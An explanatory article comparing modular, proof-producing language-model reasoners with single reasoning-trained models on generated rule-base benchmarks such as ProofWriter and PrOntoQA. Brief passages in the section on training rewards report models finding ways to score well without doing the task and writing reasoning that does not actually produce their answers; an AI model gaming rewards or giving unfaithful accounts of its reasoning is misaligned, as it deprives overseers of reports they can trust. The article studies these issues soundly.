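# Have reasoning-trained language models made modular, proof-producing reasoners obsolete?

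## Generated rule bases, proofs and the two kinds of reasoner

Automated reasoning is the branch of computer science that studies programs that draw conclusions from stated premises. For most of its history, people first had to translate the premises into logical notation. Around 2020, researchers began testing whether language models could draw conclusions from premises written in plain English. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing.

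Between 2020 and 2023, several groups built systems that reached an answer through many small, separate calls to a language model and returned a proof that a reader could check. Since late 2024, single models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 have solved many of the same problems in one long output. Whether this makes the older systems obsolete depends largely on what people want from them.

### A small rule base

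A rule base is a set of facts and if-then rules. This one has two facts and three rules:

- Fact 1: Ada is quiet.
- Fact 2: Ada is cold.
- Rule 1: Quiet things are smooth.
- Rule 2: Things that are both smooth and cold are heavy.
- Rule 3: Red things are light.

Is Ada heavy? She is, and the proof takes two steps:

1. Ada is quiet (Fact 1) and quiet things are smooth (Rule 1), so Ada is smooth.
2. Ada is smooth (step 1) and cold (Fact 2), and things both smooth and cold are heavy (Rule 2), so Ada is heavy.

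Each step names the facts, rules or earlier steps it uses, and the last step ends in the conclusion. The proof depth is the number of inference steps on the longest path from the given facts to the conclusion. It is two for this question.

Suppose a system writes "Ada is cold, so she is heavy" and answers "true". The answer is right, but the step is invalid because no rule leads from cold alone to heavy. Rule 2 also requires Ada to be smooth, which the system never established. Without Fact 1, the same sentence would produce an unsupported answer. Someone who grades only the final "true" cannot tell this response from the proper proof.

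The answer to "Is Ada red?" depends on how a missing proof is interpreted, because no fact mentions red and no rule concludes it. Under the closed-world reading, whatever the rule base cannot prove is false, so the answer is "false". Under the open-world reading, a missing proof does not make a statement false, so the answer is "unknown". Most people would answer no to "Is Ada light?" because heavy things are not light, but the rule base contains no such rule. The open-world answer is therefore "unknown". The closed-world answer is "false", but only because Rule 3 never applies to Ada.

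### RuleTaker, ProofWriter and PrOntoQA

Researchers generate such problems by program because they need hundreds of thousands of them. *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020) introduced the method that most later work follows and used it to build the RuleTaker datasets. The program draws 1 to 16 facts and 1 to 9 rules at random, in logical notation, and applies the rules until nothing new follows. Some of the derived facts become questions with the answer "true". Questions with the answer "false" come from negating derived facts or from statements that the program could not derive, so RuleTaker uses the closed-world reading. Templates then turn everything into simple English. RuleTaker has five datasets of 100,000 questions each, with maximum depths of zero (plain look-up), one, two, three and five.

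The program writes each problem in logic before putting it into English, so the correct label is always known. A symbolic solver, a conventional program that decides by fixed rules whether a conclusion follows from formulas, could answer every question from the original notation. The questions test whether a language model can do the same from the English.

RuleTaker questions require only a true or false answer. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) adds an open-world version with "unknown" as a third label, and supplies every question with its gold proofs, the reference proofs that the generating program found. Some questions have more than 3,000. A system's proof scores only if it matches one of the gold proofs exactly. Where no proof exists, the reference is "None".

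A model may also know from its training that cats are mammals and never need the stated rules. PrOntoQA, which Saparov and He (2022) presented in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, guards against this in its main version by giving the concepts invented names such as "wumpus". The program first generates a small hierarchy of concepts and properties, then a proof that moves up it, then the English text for both. Each question has exactly one gold proof, and the label is true or false. The program generates questions only about statements that it has either proved or refuted, so the open-world question does not come up.

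Even so, generated problems can contain shortcuts. In a first version of Saparov and He's problems, only one sentence in each mentioned the property in question, and InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, predicted the labels almost perfectly. It could have done so by finding that sentence and checking it for a "not". Saparov and He added a distracting sentence to every problem to prevent this.

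The PrOntoQA sentences are regular enough for a program to translate a model's written steps back into logic and grade them one at a time. Saparov and He's strictest measure requires every step on the path to be a single rule application from the gold proof. Their more lenient measures also accept a leap, as long as its conclusion follows from the problem text. Such a grader would pass "Ada is cold, so she is heavy" if the rule base implies that Ada is heavy, even though this doesn't follow from her being cold. Saparov and He preferred the most lenient measure because it agreed best with label accuracy. This seems a doubtful reason if the aim is to catch right answers with bad proofs, although leaps made up only 2.4% of the steps in their hardest problems with invented names.

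PrOntoQA questions need one, three or five steps. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) note that the usual tests stop at five steps. Theirs is one of several newer benchmarks that go deeper. In *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation*, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2025) write that template datasets like these three lack varied language and rely on overly simple rules. A high score on them is weak evidence about how a system would handle, say, an insurance contract.

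### Modular reasoners and reasoning models

A modular reasoner uses separate calls or separate models to choose the premises, draw one inference, check it and decide when to stop. A fixed program determines which call comes next. Selection-Inference (2022) and its successors are the main examples.

ProofWriter includes an early, minimal version of the idea. Tafjord and colleagues trained a model to output a single new conclusion together with its one-step proof. A loop adds that conclusion to the rule base and calls the model again until it outputs "None". On the Ada problem, the first call should return "Ada is smooth", the second "Ada is heavy" and the third "None". The program then looks for the question among the conclusions and assembles the full proof from the one-step proofs.

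They also trained the same kind of model to write the answer and the entire proof in one go. This second version, All-At-Once, produces proofs but has no modules. One could also run the loop, discard the steps and print only "true", which would be modular reasoning without a proof. Modularity and proof production are therefore separate properties, and either could become obsolete without the other. If single models learn to write reliable proofs, the modules may become unnecessary while the proofs remain useful.

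In 2020 the modules were clearly useful. Tafjord and colleagues trained both versions on problems up to depth three, then tested them at depth five under the closed-world reading. All-At-Once got 72.9% of the answers and 27.4% of the proofs right, while the loop got 98.9% and 87.8%. The loop probably did better because each call has to manage only one step, however deep the problem is.

A reasoning model is a single language model that has learned, through reinforcement learning, to write out a long series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Reinforcement learning scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The chain of thought may contain a tidy proof, but it may also contain false starts, second thoughts and repetition, and no outside program controls the order of the steps.

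### What the training rewards

The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a name that comes from *Tulu 3* (2024). Previously, the score came from a second model that predicted human preferences. *Tulu 3* replaces that model with a function that checks the response and gives a fixed reward if it is correct and zero otherwise. For mathematics problems, the function extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one.

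*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. The first, R1-Zero, was rewarded for correct final answers and for placing its reasoning between the right markers. DeepSeek's researchers deliberately put no constraint on the content of the reasoning. During training, the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. For the second model, R1, the researchers added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the text easier to read but did not test whether its steps were valid.

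A reward based only on the final answer is the same for a proper proof and a bad argument that reaches the same answer. For each question, the DeepSeek method samples 16 responses and computes each one's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from its own and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. If 12 of 16 responses to "Is Ada heavy?" end in "true" and earn 1, while the other four end in "false" and earn 0, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Every "true" response then has an advantage of about +0.58, and every "false" one about −1.73. If three of the 12 "true" responses argued "Ada is cold, so she is heavy", they would receive the same +0.58 as the responses with the proper proof.

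Over many questions, the reward discourages bad reasoning to some extent, because a model that habitually skips conditions will eventually give wrong answers. This effect is weaker when there are only two labels, since a guess is right half the time.

*PRIME* (2026) describes an exception to this recipe, in which a response is rewarded only if the answer is correct and a verifier also judges the reasoning sound, so lucky guesses earn nothing. But *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) reports that recent studies of this kind of training reward the final answer almost exclusively. It also cites a 2022 comparison in which answer-only training often left "flaky" reasoning, and supervising individual steps substantially reduced the errors. DeepSeek's researchers avoided learned graders for both steps and answers because, in large training runs, models find ways to score well without doing the task.

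### Checking and finding

A reward for valid steps is at least conceivable because checking a proof is easier than finding one. To check the proof about Ada, a reader looks up the premises each step cites and sees whether the rule fits, so a ten-step proof takes ten checks. To find the proof, someone has to decide which facts and rules to combine, and in a larger rule base most combinations don't help prove the conclusion.

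Anyone who can check a solution can in principle find one by proposing candidates and testing each. The gap between finding and checking is therefore the computation needed for search, as *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out. Whether clever methods can always avoid that search is the open question of P versus NP. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) describes easy checking combined with hard generation as the hallmark of NP-hard problems.

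Rule bases written in simple English can still be hard to reason over. *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (2021) shows that RuleTaker's sentence patterns, once they include "not", can encode any instance of 3SAT, a standard hard problem of deciding whether a long list of conditions can all hold together. Most of the generated rule bases are far easier than that. RuleTaker's own program derives everything that follows from each of them.

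Language models had trouble with search even on five-step problems. Saparov and He tested InstructGPT on problems of this length with invented names and found that 93.2% of its steps were strictly valid, yet its accuracy fell to about chance when the rules were listed in the less helpful order. Its first mistake was usually a valid step in a useless direction, and it often failed to return to a useful one. Adding worked examples of systematic search to the prompt barely helped, raising the share of correct proofs from 54.5% to 55%. These results were a natural reason to hand the search to an outside program.

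The advantage of checking doesn't extend to "unknown", which has no short proof. To confirm that nothing makes Ada red, a checker has to search the rule base and establish that no derivation exists. The same holds for a closed-world "false".

### Four senses of "obsolete"

A newer system can beat an older one on answer accuracy, the share of questions whose final label is right. On familiar kinds of problem, the modular systems never had much of a lead in accuracy. The model that Clark and colleagues trained in 2020 gave no reasons for its answers, yet it got 99.8% of depth-five questions right after training on problems of the same depth.

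The newer kind of reasoner can also beat the older one on step validity, meaning whether each written step follows from the premises it cites. Step validity can differ widely from accuracy. Tafjord and colleagues compared the All-At-Once version of ProofWriter with PRover, an earlier system that classified which facts and rules belonged in the proof. At depth five, both got 99.3% of the answers right, but only 65.1% of PRover's proofs and 86.4% of ProofWriter's matched a gold proof.

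Proofs can also be judged on causal faithfulness, which is whether the written reasoning produced the answer. When the ProofWriter loop answers "true", an earlier call has derived the statement, so the proof records the steps taken, although what happens inside each call remains opaque. The All-At-Once version writes its answer before its proof, so even a flawless proof could be a rationalisation. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can write reasoning that is easy to check but has no bearing on its answer, or depend on reasoning too vague for anyone else to check.

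To measure the first problem, they cut a model's reasoning short at successive points and forced an answer each time. If the model already gives its final answer near the start, the rest of the reasoning has little effect on it, and so has low causal importance. During training that rewarded only correct answers, causal importance fell on 19 of 40 tasks. The main results come from a model with 3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and it could learn many of the tasks without writing any reasoning. Where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points, causal importance reliably rose too. The result is a reason for caution about answer-only rewards, but it would be rash to treat it as a measurement of today's largest models.

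The last sense is the amount of computation required. The ProofWriter loop derives everything it can before it looks at the question. Its depth-five rule bases have about ten derivable conclusions on average in the closed-world version, which means about eleven calls to an 11-billion-parameter model where All-At-Once needs one. A single pass does not always take less computation, however, because a reasoning model may write a great deal before it answers. In training, DeepSeek allowed R1-Zero up to 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words) per response, and later 65,536.

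## Selection-Inference and its successors: reasoning by separate modules

The ProofWriter loop does not use the question to choose what to derive, so it derives everything it can. In a large rule base, most of those derivations are unnecessary. In *Selection-Inference*, Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022) kept the loop but used the question to choose each inference. At DeepMind, they had first tested the company's Gopher language models on 50 reasoning tasks and found them fairly good at single inferences but poor at chains of them. Even the largest model, with 280 billion parameters, scored on average only 13.6% above chance across the 38 multiple-choice tasks. It therefore made sense to ask a model for one inference at a time and have a program chain them together.

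### The loop on the Ada problem

Each round consists of two calls to a language model. The selection call receives the question and the context, which at the start is just the given facts and rules, and picks the statements for one inference. The inference call receives only those statements and writes one conclusion. The program adds the conclusion to the context, and the next round begins. If all goes well, "Is Ada heavy?" takes two rounds:

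1. The selection call picks Rule 1 (quiet things are smooth) and Fact 1 (Ada is quiet). The inference call concludes that Ada is smooth, which joins the context as a sixth statement.
2. The selection call picks Rule 2 (things that are both smooth and cold are heavy), the new statement and Fact 2 (Ada is cold). The inference call concludes that Ada is heavy.

One of the conclusions now matches the statement in the question, so the program returns "true".

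When the model could write selections freely, they often included made-up facts. Creswell and her co-authors therefore had the program use the model to calculate how likely each sentence in the context was to come next, and select the most likely one. The program repeats this until the selection is complete. Every statement in the selection then comes from the context, though the selection can still be useless.

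This first version could not determine when to stop. It ran for a fixed number of rounds, set on ProofWriter to the depth of the problem, which nobody would know in advance for an unfamiliar rule base. It also handled "false" crudely. Creswell and colleagues left out the "unknown" questions and had the program return "false" whenever no conclusion matched the statement. A "false" could therefore mean either that the system had derived the opposite or that it had derived nothing useful.

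They claimed that the design was more accurate than the same model answering in one pass, and that its written trace really produced the answer, because the inference call was not given the question and so could not work backwards from it.

### How much accuracy the modules added

The main experiment used ten tasks, five from ProofWriter, at depths from zero to five, and five from bAbI, a set of toy problems such as working out which room an apple is in. The models had no extra training, only five worked examples in each prompt. A Gopher model with 7 billion parameters averaged 58.75% inside the Selection-Inference loop, 41.32% with an ordinary chain of thought and 2.94% when it answered directly. The 280-billion-parameter model, 40 times as large, averaged 44.03% with a chain of thought and 31.19% when it answered directly.

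The 41.32% is a fairer baseline than the 2.94%, which makes the gain look bigger than it was. The 2.94% comes from a test in which the output had to match the right answer word for word. When the small model only had to rate a list of possible answers, it scored 57.31%, nearly as much as the loop scored on the stricter test. A list makes guessing easier, so the two scores aren't directly comparable, but much of the small model's failure on the stricter test probably came from not putting its answer in the expected form.

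The lead also shrank as ProofWriter problems got deeper, although the loop should have been most useful there. It was clear only at depths zero and one. Creswell and colleagues attributed this partly to selection, which they could not get to work well through prompting alone. When they trained separate models for selection and inference on single steps from ProofWriter's gold proofs, accuracy on that dataset rose from 57.93% to 78.95%. The inference model, which combines two or three selected statements, passed 99% on its own task after 300 training steps. The selection model, which chooses the statements to combine, trained for 40,000 steps and still had trouble with the early choices in deep problems, which require planning.

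### Faithful Reasoning: when to stop and which path to follow

Three months later, Creswell and Shanahan (2022) added the missing parts in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* and defined what makes a trace valid. A reasoning step is a pair (*s*, *i*), where *s* is the set of selected statements and *i* is the conclusion. A trace is a context and a sequence of such steps. It is connected if every selected statement is in the context or is the conclusion of an earlier step. It is valid if it is connected and each *i* follows logically from its *s*.

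Suppose a trace selects Rule 2 and "Ada is cold" and concludes "Ada is heavy". The trace is connected, because both selected statements are in the rule base, but it isn't valid.

The design ensures that the reasoning steps are connected, but not that they are valid. The selection model outputs labels such as "sent 3", and the program replaces each label with the sentence it stands for, so the model cannot make up a premise. Whether the conclusion follows from the selected premises depends on the inference model. Creswell and Shanahan use "faithful" to mean both that each step is valid and that the reasoning is causally faithful, and the program guarantees only part of this.

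A third model, the halter, decides when to stop. After each inference, it receives the question and the latest conclusion and outputs whether the question can now be answered. If so, it receives a second prompt with the conclusion and the possible answers, but not the question, and picks the answer that best matches the conclusion. If the system reaches the maximum number of rounds first, it returns "unknown". For ProofWriter, Creswell and Shanahan merged the two prompts into one, so the halter also receives the question when it answers.

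The fourth model is a value function, which estimates whether the latest step in a partial trace is a good one. Its training examples of bad steps came from replacing one premise in a gold proof with a random statement and letting the inference model draw a conclusion from the result. The value function guides a beam search, which keeps several partial traces at once so that the system can recover from a bad first choice. With a beam of two and five candidate steps per trace, for example, the system would extend each of the two traces in five ways, score all ten results and keep the best two.

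All four models were versions of Chinchilla, another DeepMind language model, with 7 billion parameters. The baselines used the same size of model. On ProofWriter questions with a provable "true" or "false" answer, the accuracies in per cent were:

| System | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model writes proof and answer | 70.9 | 65.0 | 65.5 | 60.4 | 65.4 |
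| One model writes the proof, halter answers | 97.0 | 93.1 | 84.8 | 44.6 | 79.9 |
| The same with search | 98.7 | 96.0 | 90.3 | 56.8 | 85.4 |
| Selection and inference, halter answers | 98.3 | 94.1 | 82.4 | 38.4 | 78.3 |
| The same with search | 99.4 | 98.1 | 92.0 | 63.4 | 88.1 |

The full system beat the one-pass baseline by almost 23 points, but most of that gain came from the halter and the search rather than from separating selection from inference. Without search, a single model that wrote the whole proof did slightly better than the two separate models, as long as the halter gave the answer. With search, the separate models were 2.7 points ahead.

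The low figures at depth five make the system look worse than it is, because an answer of "Unknown" counted as wrong, while the one-pass baseline always had to commit to an answer and could expect 50% from guessing. When Creswell and Shanahan counted only the questions that their system answered, accuracy was nearly perfect at every depth. This is an advantage for someone who would rather have no answer than a wrong one.

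They also tested the system on school science questions from EntailmentBank, a dataset of proofs written by human experts. Of these experiments, this one showed most clearly that a system can answer more accurately while writing worse proofs. With irrelevant statements mixed into the context, the full modular system answered 72.9% of questions correctly. The single proof-writing model with the halter and search answered 76.2% correctly, but its proofs contained made-up facts in 40% of problems, while the modular system's proofs contained none.

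### Comparing the steps with the gold proof

Both DeepMind papers use Jaccard similarity to compare the systems' steps with ProofWriter's gold proofs. This is the number of steps that two proofs share divided by the number that appear in either. A system that found both steps of the Ada proof and added a useless third would score two thirds.

In the first paper, the trained Selection-Inference system overlapped more with the gold proofs than the same 7-billion-parameter model trained to write all the steps in one pass. The one-pass model found most of the right steps, but it often put them in the wrong order, repeated some and added unnecessary ones. In the second paper, the modular systems again had the highest overlap on full steps and on the choice of premises. The one-pass baselines did better on intermediate conclusions alone, but they often paired a correct conclusion with premises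 that didn't support it.

The second comparison somewhat favours the modular system because it excludes problems answered with "unknown", which let that system, but not the one-pass baselines, skip hard problems. Overlap also penalises valid proofs that differ from the gold proof.

### A learned verifier and a backward search

Yang, Deng and Chen (2022) point out in *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search* that a model tends to produce valid but irrelevant steps when the goal is hidden from it, and tends to make up steps that lead straight to the goal when it can see it. Their system, NLProofS, shows the goal to the model that writes the steps and uses a separate verifier to check them. The verifier sees only a step's premises and conclusion, and scores the step from 0 to 1. A proof's score is that of its weakest step, and the system searches for the proof with the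 highest score. On EntailmentBank with distracting statements, 33.3% of its proofs matched the expert proof completely, against 27.7% for the best earlier system. When the researchers checked 100 steps from each system by hand, 77% of those from NLProofS were valid, compared with 43% for a model that wrote the proof in one pass.

The verifier accounts for less of this than the paper's title suggests. Without search, the stepwise model got 31.8% of the proofs completely right, and search added 1.5 points, no more than the variation between training runs. Writing the proof step by step, rather than in one go, added 4.7 points in the same code. Yang and colleagues also replaced parts of the system with near-perfect versions that had access to the gold proof. Replacing the verifier raised the score by only 0.8 points, since a verifier can't help much if the right step is never proposed, while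 replacing the step-writer raised it by 29.2. The verifier mattered far more on the generated RuleTaker problems, where the system also had to reject false statements. Without the verifier's scores, answer accuracy on those problems fell from 99.3% to 67.0%.

*LAMBADA* (Kazemi, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reversed the direction of the search by starting from the goal and looking for rules that could establish it, a method called backward chaining. For "Ada is heavy", a fact-checking call finds no fact that proves or disproves the goal. A rule-selection call then finds that Rule 2 ends in "heavy", and a decomposition call turns the rule's conditions into two new goals, "Ada is smooth" and "Ada is cold". The second is a given fact, and the first follows by Rule 1 from "Ada is quiet", which is also a given fact. A fourth kind of call checks whether the rule's conclusion agrees with the goal or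 negates it. For "Is Ada red?", no fact settles the question and no rule ends in "red", so the search ends almost at once with "unknown", whereas a forward system has no such natural stopping point.

LAMBADA, Selection-Inference and chain of thought all used PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. On the deepest ProofWriter problems, with "unknown" as a possible answer, LAMBADA's relative accuracy gain was 56% over Selection-Inference and 44% over chain of thought. On five-step PrOntoQA problems, the gains were 113% and 37%. LAMBADA also made 11.8 times fewer model calls than Selection-Inference on the deepest ProofWriter problems, but still many more than chain of thought, which needs one.

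Kazemi and colleagues examined why Selection-Inference performed so badly. Its context grows with every conclusion, so each later selection has more to choose from, and later conclusions were less likely to be on the path to the proof. It also repeated conclusions. Among five-round runs that missed an existing proof, only 29% had five different conclusions, and 7% had the same conclusion in every round.

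The chain of thought had a different weakness, which was that it often reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Kazemi and colleagues hand-checked its reasoning on 50 deep problems that it had correctly labeled "true" or "false", and found that only 28% of the chains were correct. In 48%, the main fault was a made-up fact or rule, usually one that provided a shortcut to the answer. LAMBADA's proofs were mostly correct on the same kind of sample. Asking for the chain of thought in backward order made its proofs worse, so LAMBADA's accuracy depended on its separate calls and not just on working backward.

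In the same paper, Kazemi and colleagues report that smaller versions of PaLM did much worse at the individual tasks. They argue that the right amount of decomposition depends on the model, because weaker models need a problem split into smaller pieces. On that view, the ideal number of modules falls as models improve, and modules might lose their purpose.

### What hiding the question guarantees

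The accuracy claim depended on the models available at the time, but the claim about causal faithfulness rests on the system's structure, so better models do not automatically overturn it.

The structure of Selection-Inference guarantees that the inference call cannot write "Ada is heavy" just because the question asks about heaviness, since the call never receives the question. If the selection contains only Rule 1 and Fact 1, the natural conclusion is that Ada is smooth. As in the ProofWriter loop, an answer of "true" also requires that some call has written the matching conclusion, so changing an early conclusion and rerunning the later rounds may change the answer.

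A causally faithful trace can still contain invalid steps. One trace that Creswell and colleagues print applies the rule "If Erin is smart and Erin is rough then Erin is white" to the facts that Erin is green and rough, and concludes that she is white. The step is invalid because neither fact establishes that Erin is smart. Its conclusion is true, because another rule makes all rough things white, and the final answer is also correct. The trace is causally faithful because the invalid step helped to produce that answer. A reader can at least see the mistake, and much of the trace's value for human oversight would come from this.

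The later system's search did not reliably remove such steps. Creswell and Shanahan print the ten ProofWriter traces that their value function scored highest. All ten reach the right answer, but three contain a step that combines facts about two different animals to apply a rule whose two conditions must both hold for the same animal. For example, one rule requires something that is green and needs the mouse, but the trace applies it to a green dog and a bald eagle that needs the mouse. The inference model's accuracy of at least 99.9% on ProofWriter does not cover these steps, because it applies only when the selection was valid.

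The trace lists the premises that the selection call chose but not why it chose them. Because that call receives the question, it could in principle arrive at an answer first and then choose premises that lead the inference call to it. The trace also doesn't show what happens inside the inference call, which may draw on something the model learned in training rather than on the selected statements.

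One of Creswell and Shanahan's own tests suggests that their modular system's answers depend on the facts it is given. They removed all the facts from ProofWriter problems, leaving only the rules, so that no valid proof was possible. The one-pass baseline lost only 4.3 points of accuracy, which suggests it had hardly been using the facts. The modular system without search fell by 48.8 points to 29.5%, and it correctly returned "unknown" in 69.7% of cases. They conclude that only their system reliably uses its reasoning to answer.

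The comparison supports them, but the two percentages add up to 99.2%, so the modular system was almost always right on the roughly 30% of problems where it gave a definite answer. It had no facts to reason from, so a proof can't explain this accuracy. The selection call and the ProofWriter version of the halter both receive the question, and one of them probably picked up on a rule whose conclusion resembled it. Kazemi and colleagues found such a shortcut in ProofWriter. In 9.2% of the questions that need at least one step, some rule's conclusion is identical to the statement in question, and the statement is then provable 98.9% of the time. They write that the modules in Selection-Inference and LAMBADA are immune to these patterns, but the rules-only test makes it hard to believe that every modular system is.

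*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested restricting what a model sees as it reasons, using ordinary questions rather than rule bases. A model related to Anthropic's Claude 1.3 split a question into subquestions, answered each one in a fresh context without the original question, and then gave a final answer with the subanswers in view. For comparison, the same model also worked through subquestions in a single context and, separately, wrote a normal chain of thought.

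When the researchers inserted mistakes into the written reasoning, the final answer changed 9.6% of the time with a chain of thought, 28.7% with subquestions answered in one context and 33.6% with subquestions answered in separate contexts. Most of that improvement came from the question-and-answer format. Separating the contexts mattered more in a second test, in which the prompt contained something misleading, such as a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points with a chain of thought, 16.0 with subquestions in one context and only 3.6 with separate contexts. A call that never receives the misleading hint can't follow it, but the last call does receive it, which may explain why some of the bias remained.

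The separation lowered accuracy, which was 81.8% without any interference, compared with 86.0% for the chain of thought. By 2023, at least on these questions, the reverse of the first claim for modules was already true, while the second claim still held in a weaker form.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose each step of a proof is sound with probability *p*, independently of the other steps. A proof is sound only if all its steps are, so a proof with *n* steps is sound with probability *p*ⁿ. Here *n* counts every step in the proof, so it can be larger than the proof's depth.

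If each step is sound with probability *p* = 0.95, a five-step proof is sound about 77% of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77), which might be tolerable, but a 22-step proof is sound only about 32% of the time (0.95²² ≈ 0.32). Raising *p* to 0.99 increases the latter figure to about 80% (0.99²² ≈ 0.80). A small improvement in per-step reliability can therefore determine whether long proofs are usable.

This calculation applies to modular systems as much as to a single model writing a long chain of reasoning, though people sometimes offer it as an argument against the single model. A modular system also has to get every step right, and each step requires both a good selection and a good inference. If the selection is right 96% of the time and the inference 99%, *p* is about 0.95. Modules help only if they raise *p*, for instance by making each task simpler, or if they catch errors.

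The results from Creswell and Shanahan are worse than the formula predicts from short problems. Their system without search got 98.3% of the one-step problems right. If every step were that reliable, it should have got about 92% of the five-step problems right, but it got 38.4%. The comparison is rough because it uses answers rather than proofs and counts "unknown" as a failure, but the gap is much too large to ignore. The steps in a deep problem are evidently harder than the step in a shallow one because there are more wrong steps to choose from, so *p* falls as *n* grows.

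Catching errors can make a long proof much more likely to be sound. Suppose a checker accepts every sound step and rejects 80% of the unsound ones, and the system tries again after each rejection. Out of 100 proposed steps at *p* = 0.95, the checker would accept the 95 sound ones and one of the five unsound ones. About 99% of the accepted steps (95 of 96) would then be sound, which raises the chance that a 22-step proof is sound from 32% to about 79%.

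Checking and retrying helps only if the checker makes different mistakes from the model it checks. If both misread a sentence in the same way, retrying achieves nothing. The learned checkers of 2022 fell short of this. Even with the NLProofS verifier, 23% of sampled steps were invalid, and at that rate fewer than half of three-step proofs would be sound. A symbolic solver doesn't make such mistakes, but it can only check steps that have been translated into logic.

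## The PrOntoQA study of 2023 to 2025: reasoning models reach near-perfect accuracy

LAMBADA used four kinds of model call to search backward through a PrOntoQA problem. McGinness and Baumgartner (2025), in *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, instead described the search in a prompt and had the model solve the whole problem in a single call. They tested nine leading models this way over eighteen months, so their results cover the change from ordinary models to reasoning models.

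The first round, in December 2023, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro. The second, in September 2024, tested GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and a Claude model from Anthropic. The third, in June 2025, tested three reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The paper lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet among its models but gives results for Claude Opus. *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls* (McGinness and Baumgartner, 2025), which covers the first two rounds, explains that the researchers chose Claude 3 Opus because it did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a preliminary test.

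### The problems and the prompts

Each model received up to 300 generated problems, 100 each at one, two and three steps. The problems use familiar words but relate them falsely (a "false ontology"), and include distractors, statements that the proof doesn't need. In the paper's example, every sheep is a feline, every feline is a snake and every snake is luminous, so Alex the sheep is luminous. Alex is also a vertebrate, and every vertebrate is a cow, but these statements don't help prove that Alex is luminous. A model that relies on real-world facts about sheep will probably make a mistake.

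There were six prompts. The first contained only the problem, the second also asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the third added a worked example. The other three explained search strategies from automated theorem proving:

- Bottom-up reasoning applies the rules to the facts until the statement in question or its negation appears.
- Top-down reasoning is the backward chaining that LAMBADA used.
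- The magic set method first works backward to find the relevant rules, then works forward using only those.

McGinness and Baumgartner took the last "True" or "False" in a response as its answer. They counted an unclear answer as "false", which is right about half the time. They rechecked by hand only the answers marked wrong, so any remaining marking errors probably favour the models. They calculated that a model that guessed on all 300 problems would almost always score between about 41% and 59%.

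### Accuracy in the three rounds

All nine models received the first four prompts. Their accuracies in per cent were:

| Model | Year | Problem only | Step by step | Worked example | Bottom-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | 47 | 65 | 66 | 69 |
| Gemini Pro | 2023 | 48 | 40.7 | 74 | 72 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 83 | 75 | 94 | 95 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 93.3 | 93 | 93 | 95.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2024 | 83 | 83.7 | 85 | 97.3 |
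| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 73.3 | 86.3 | 92 | 98.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 94.3 | 95.7 | 91.7 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 89.7 | 98.7 | 99.3 | 100 |
| o3 | 2025 | 96.7 | 90.7 | 100 | 100 |

The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro come from the paper's check for contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the test material in training. McGinness and Baumgartner changed the names in the problems, for example from "animal" to "angel", and accuracy on the problem-only prompt rose from 89.7% to 99.3%. New names don't make the logic easier, so the lower figure may be noise or a misprint for 98.7%. Either way, the check gives no sign that the model had memorised the benchmark.

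McGinness and Baumgartner attribute the improvement from 2023 to 2024 to prompting, including prompting built into the product. GPT-4 answered in about two tokens when given only the problem, essentially "True" or "False". GPT-4o wrote 300 tokens and Claude 3 Opus 316, so both were already reasoning step by step, because of either their training or hidden instructions. Asking GPT-4o to reason made no difference to its accuracy. No 2024 model was significantly better than GPT-4 when GPT-4 had a worked example or a strategy to follow.

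The later paper attributes the improvement from 2024 to 2025 to training models to think before they answer, and calls the arrival of thinking models a paradigm shift. This is a change from *Reasoning Stalls*, where a footnote treats the hidden chain of thought in OpenAI's o1 as a further sign that future gains would probably come from prompt engineering.

The evidence for the second attribution is weaker than for the first. The token counts show directly that the 2024 models had begun to reason without being asked. For 2025, the study compares models from different companies that also differ in size and training data, so no pair differs only in reasoning training. Comparing R1 with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base, would have come much closer to isolating the effect of that training.

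R1's results are also weak evidence for the claim. Its accuracy ranged from 91.7% to 97% across five prompts, while GPT-4 had reached 98.7% in 2023 with the top-down prompt. The gap between their best scores is only about five problems in 300, and the prompts may have favoured the older models, so GPT-4 was not necessarily the better reasoner. In the first round, reported in *Steamroller Problems* (2024), McGinness and Baumgartner tried between two and ten versions of each prompt and kept the most accurate one. They later reused these prompts. Still, these figures don't clearly show any large advantage from R1's training, other than not needing a good prompt.

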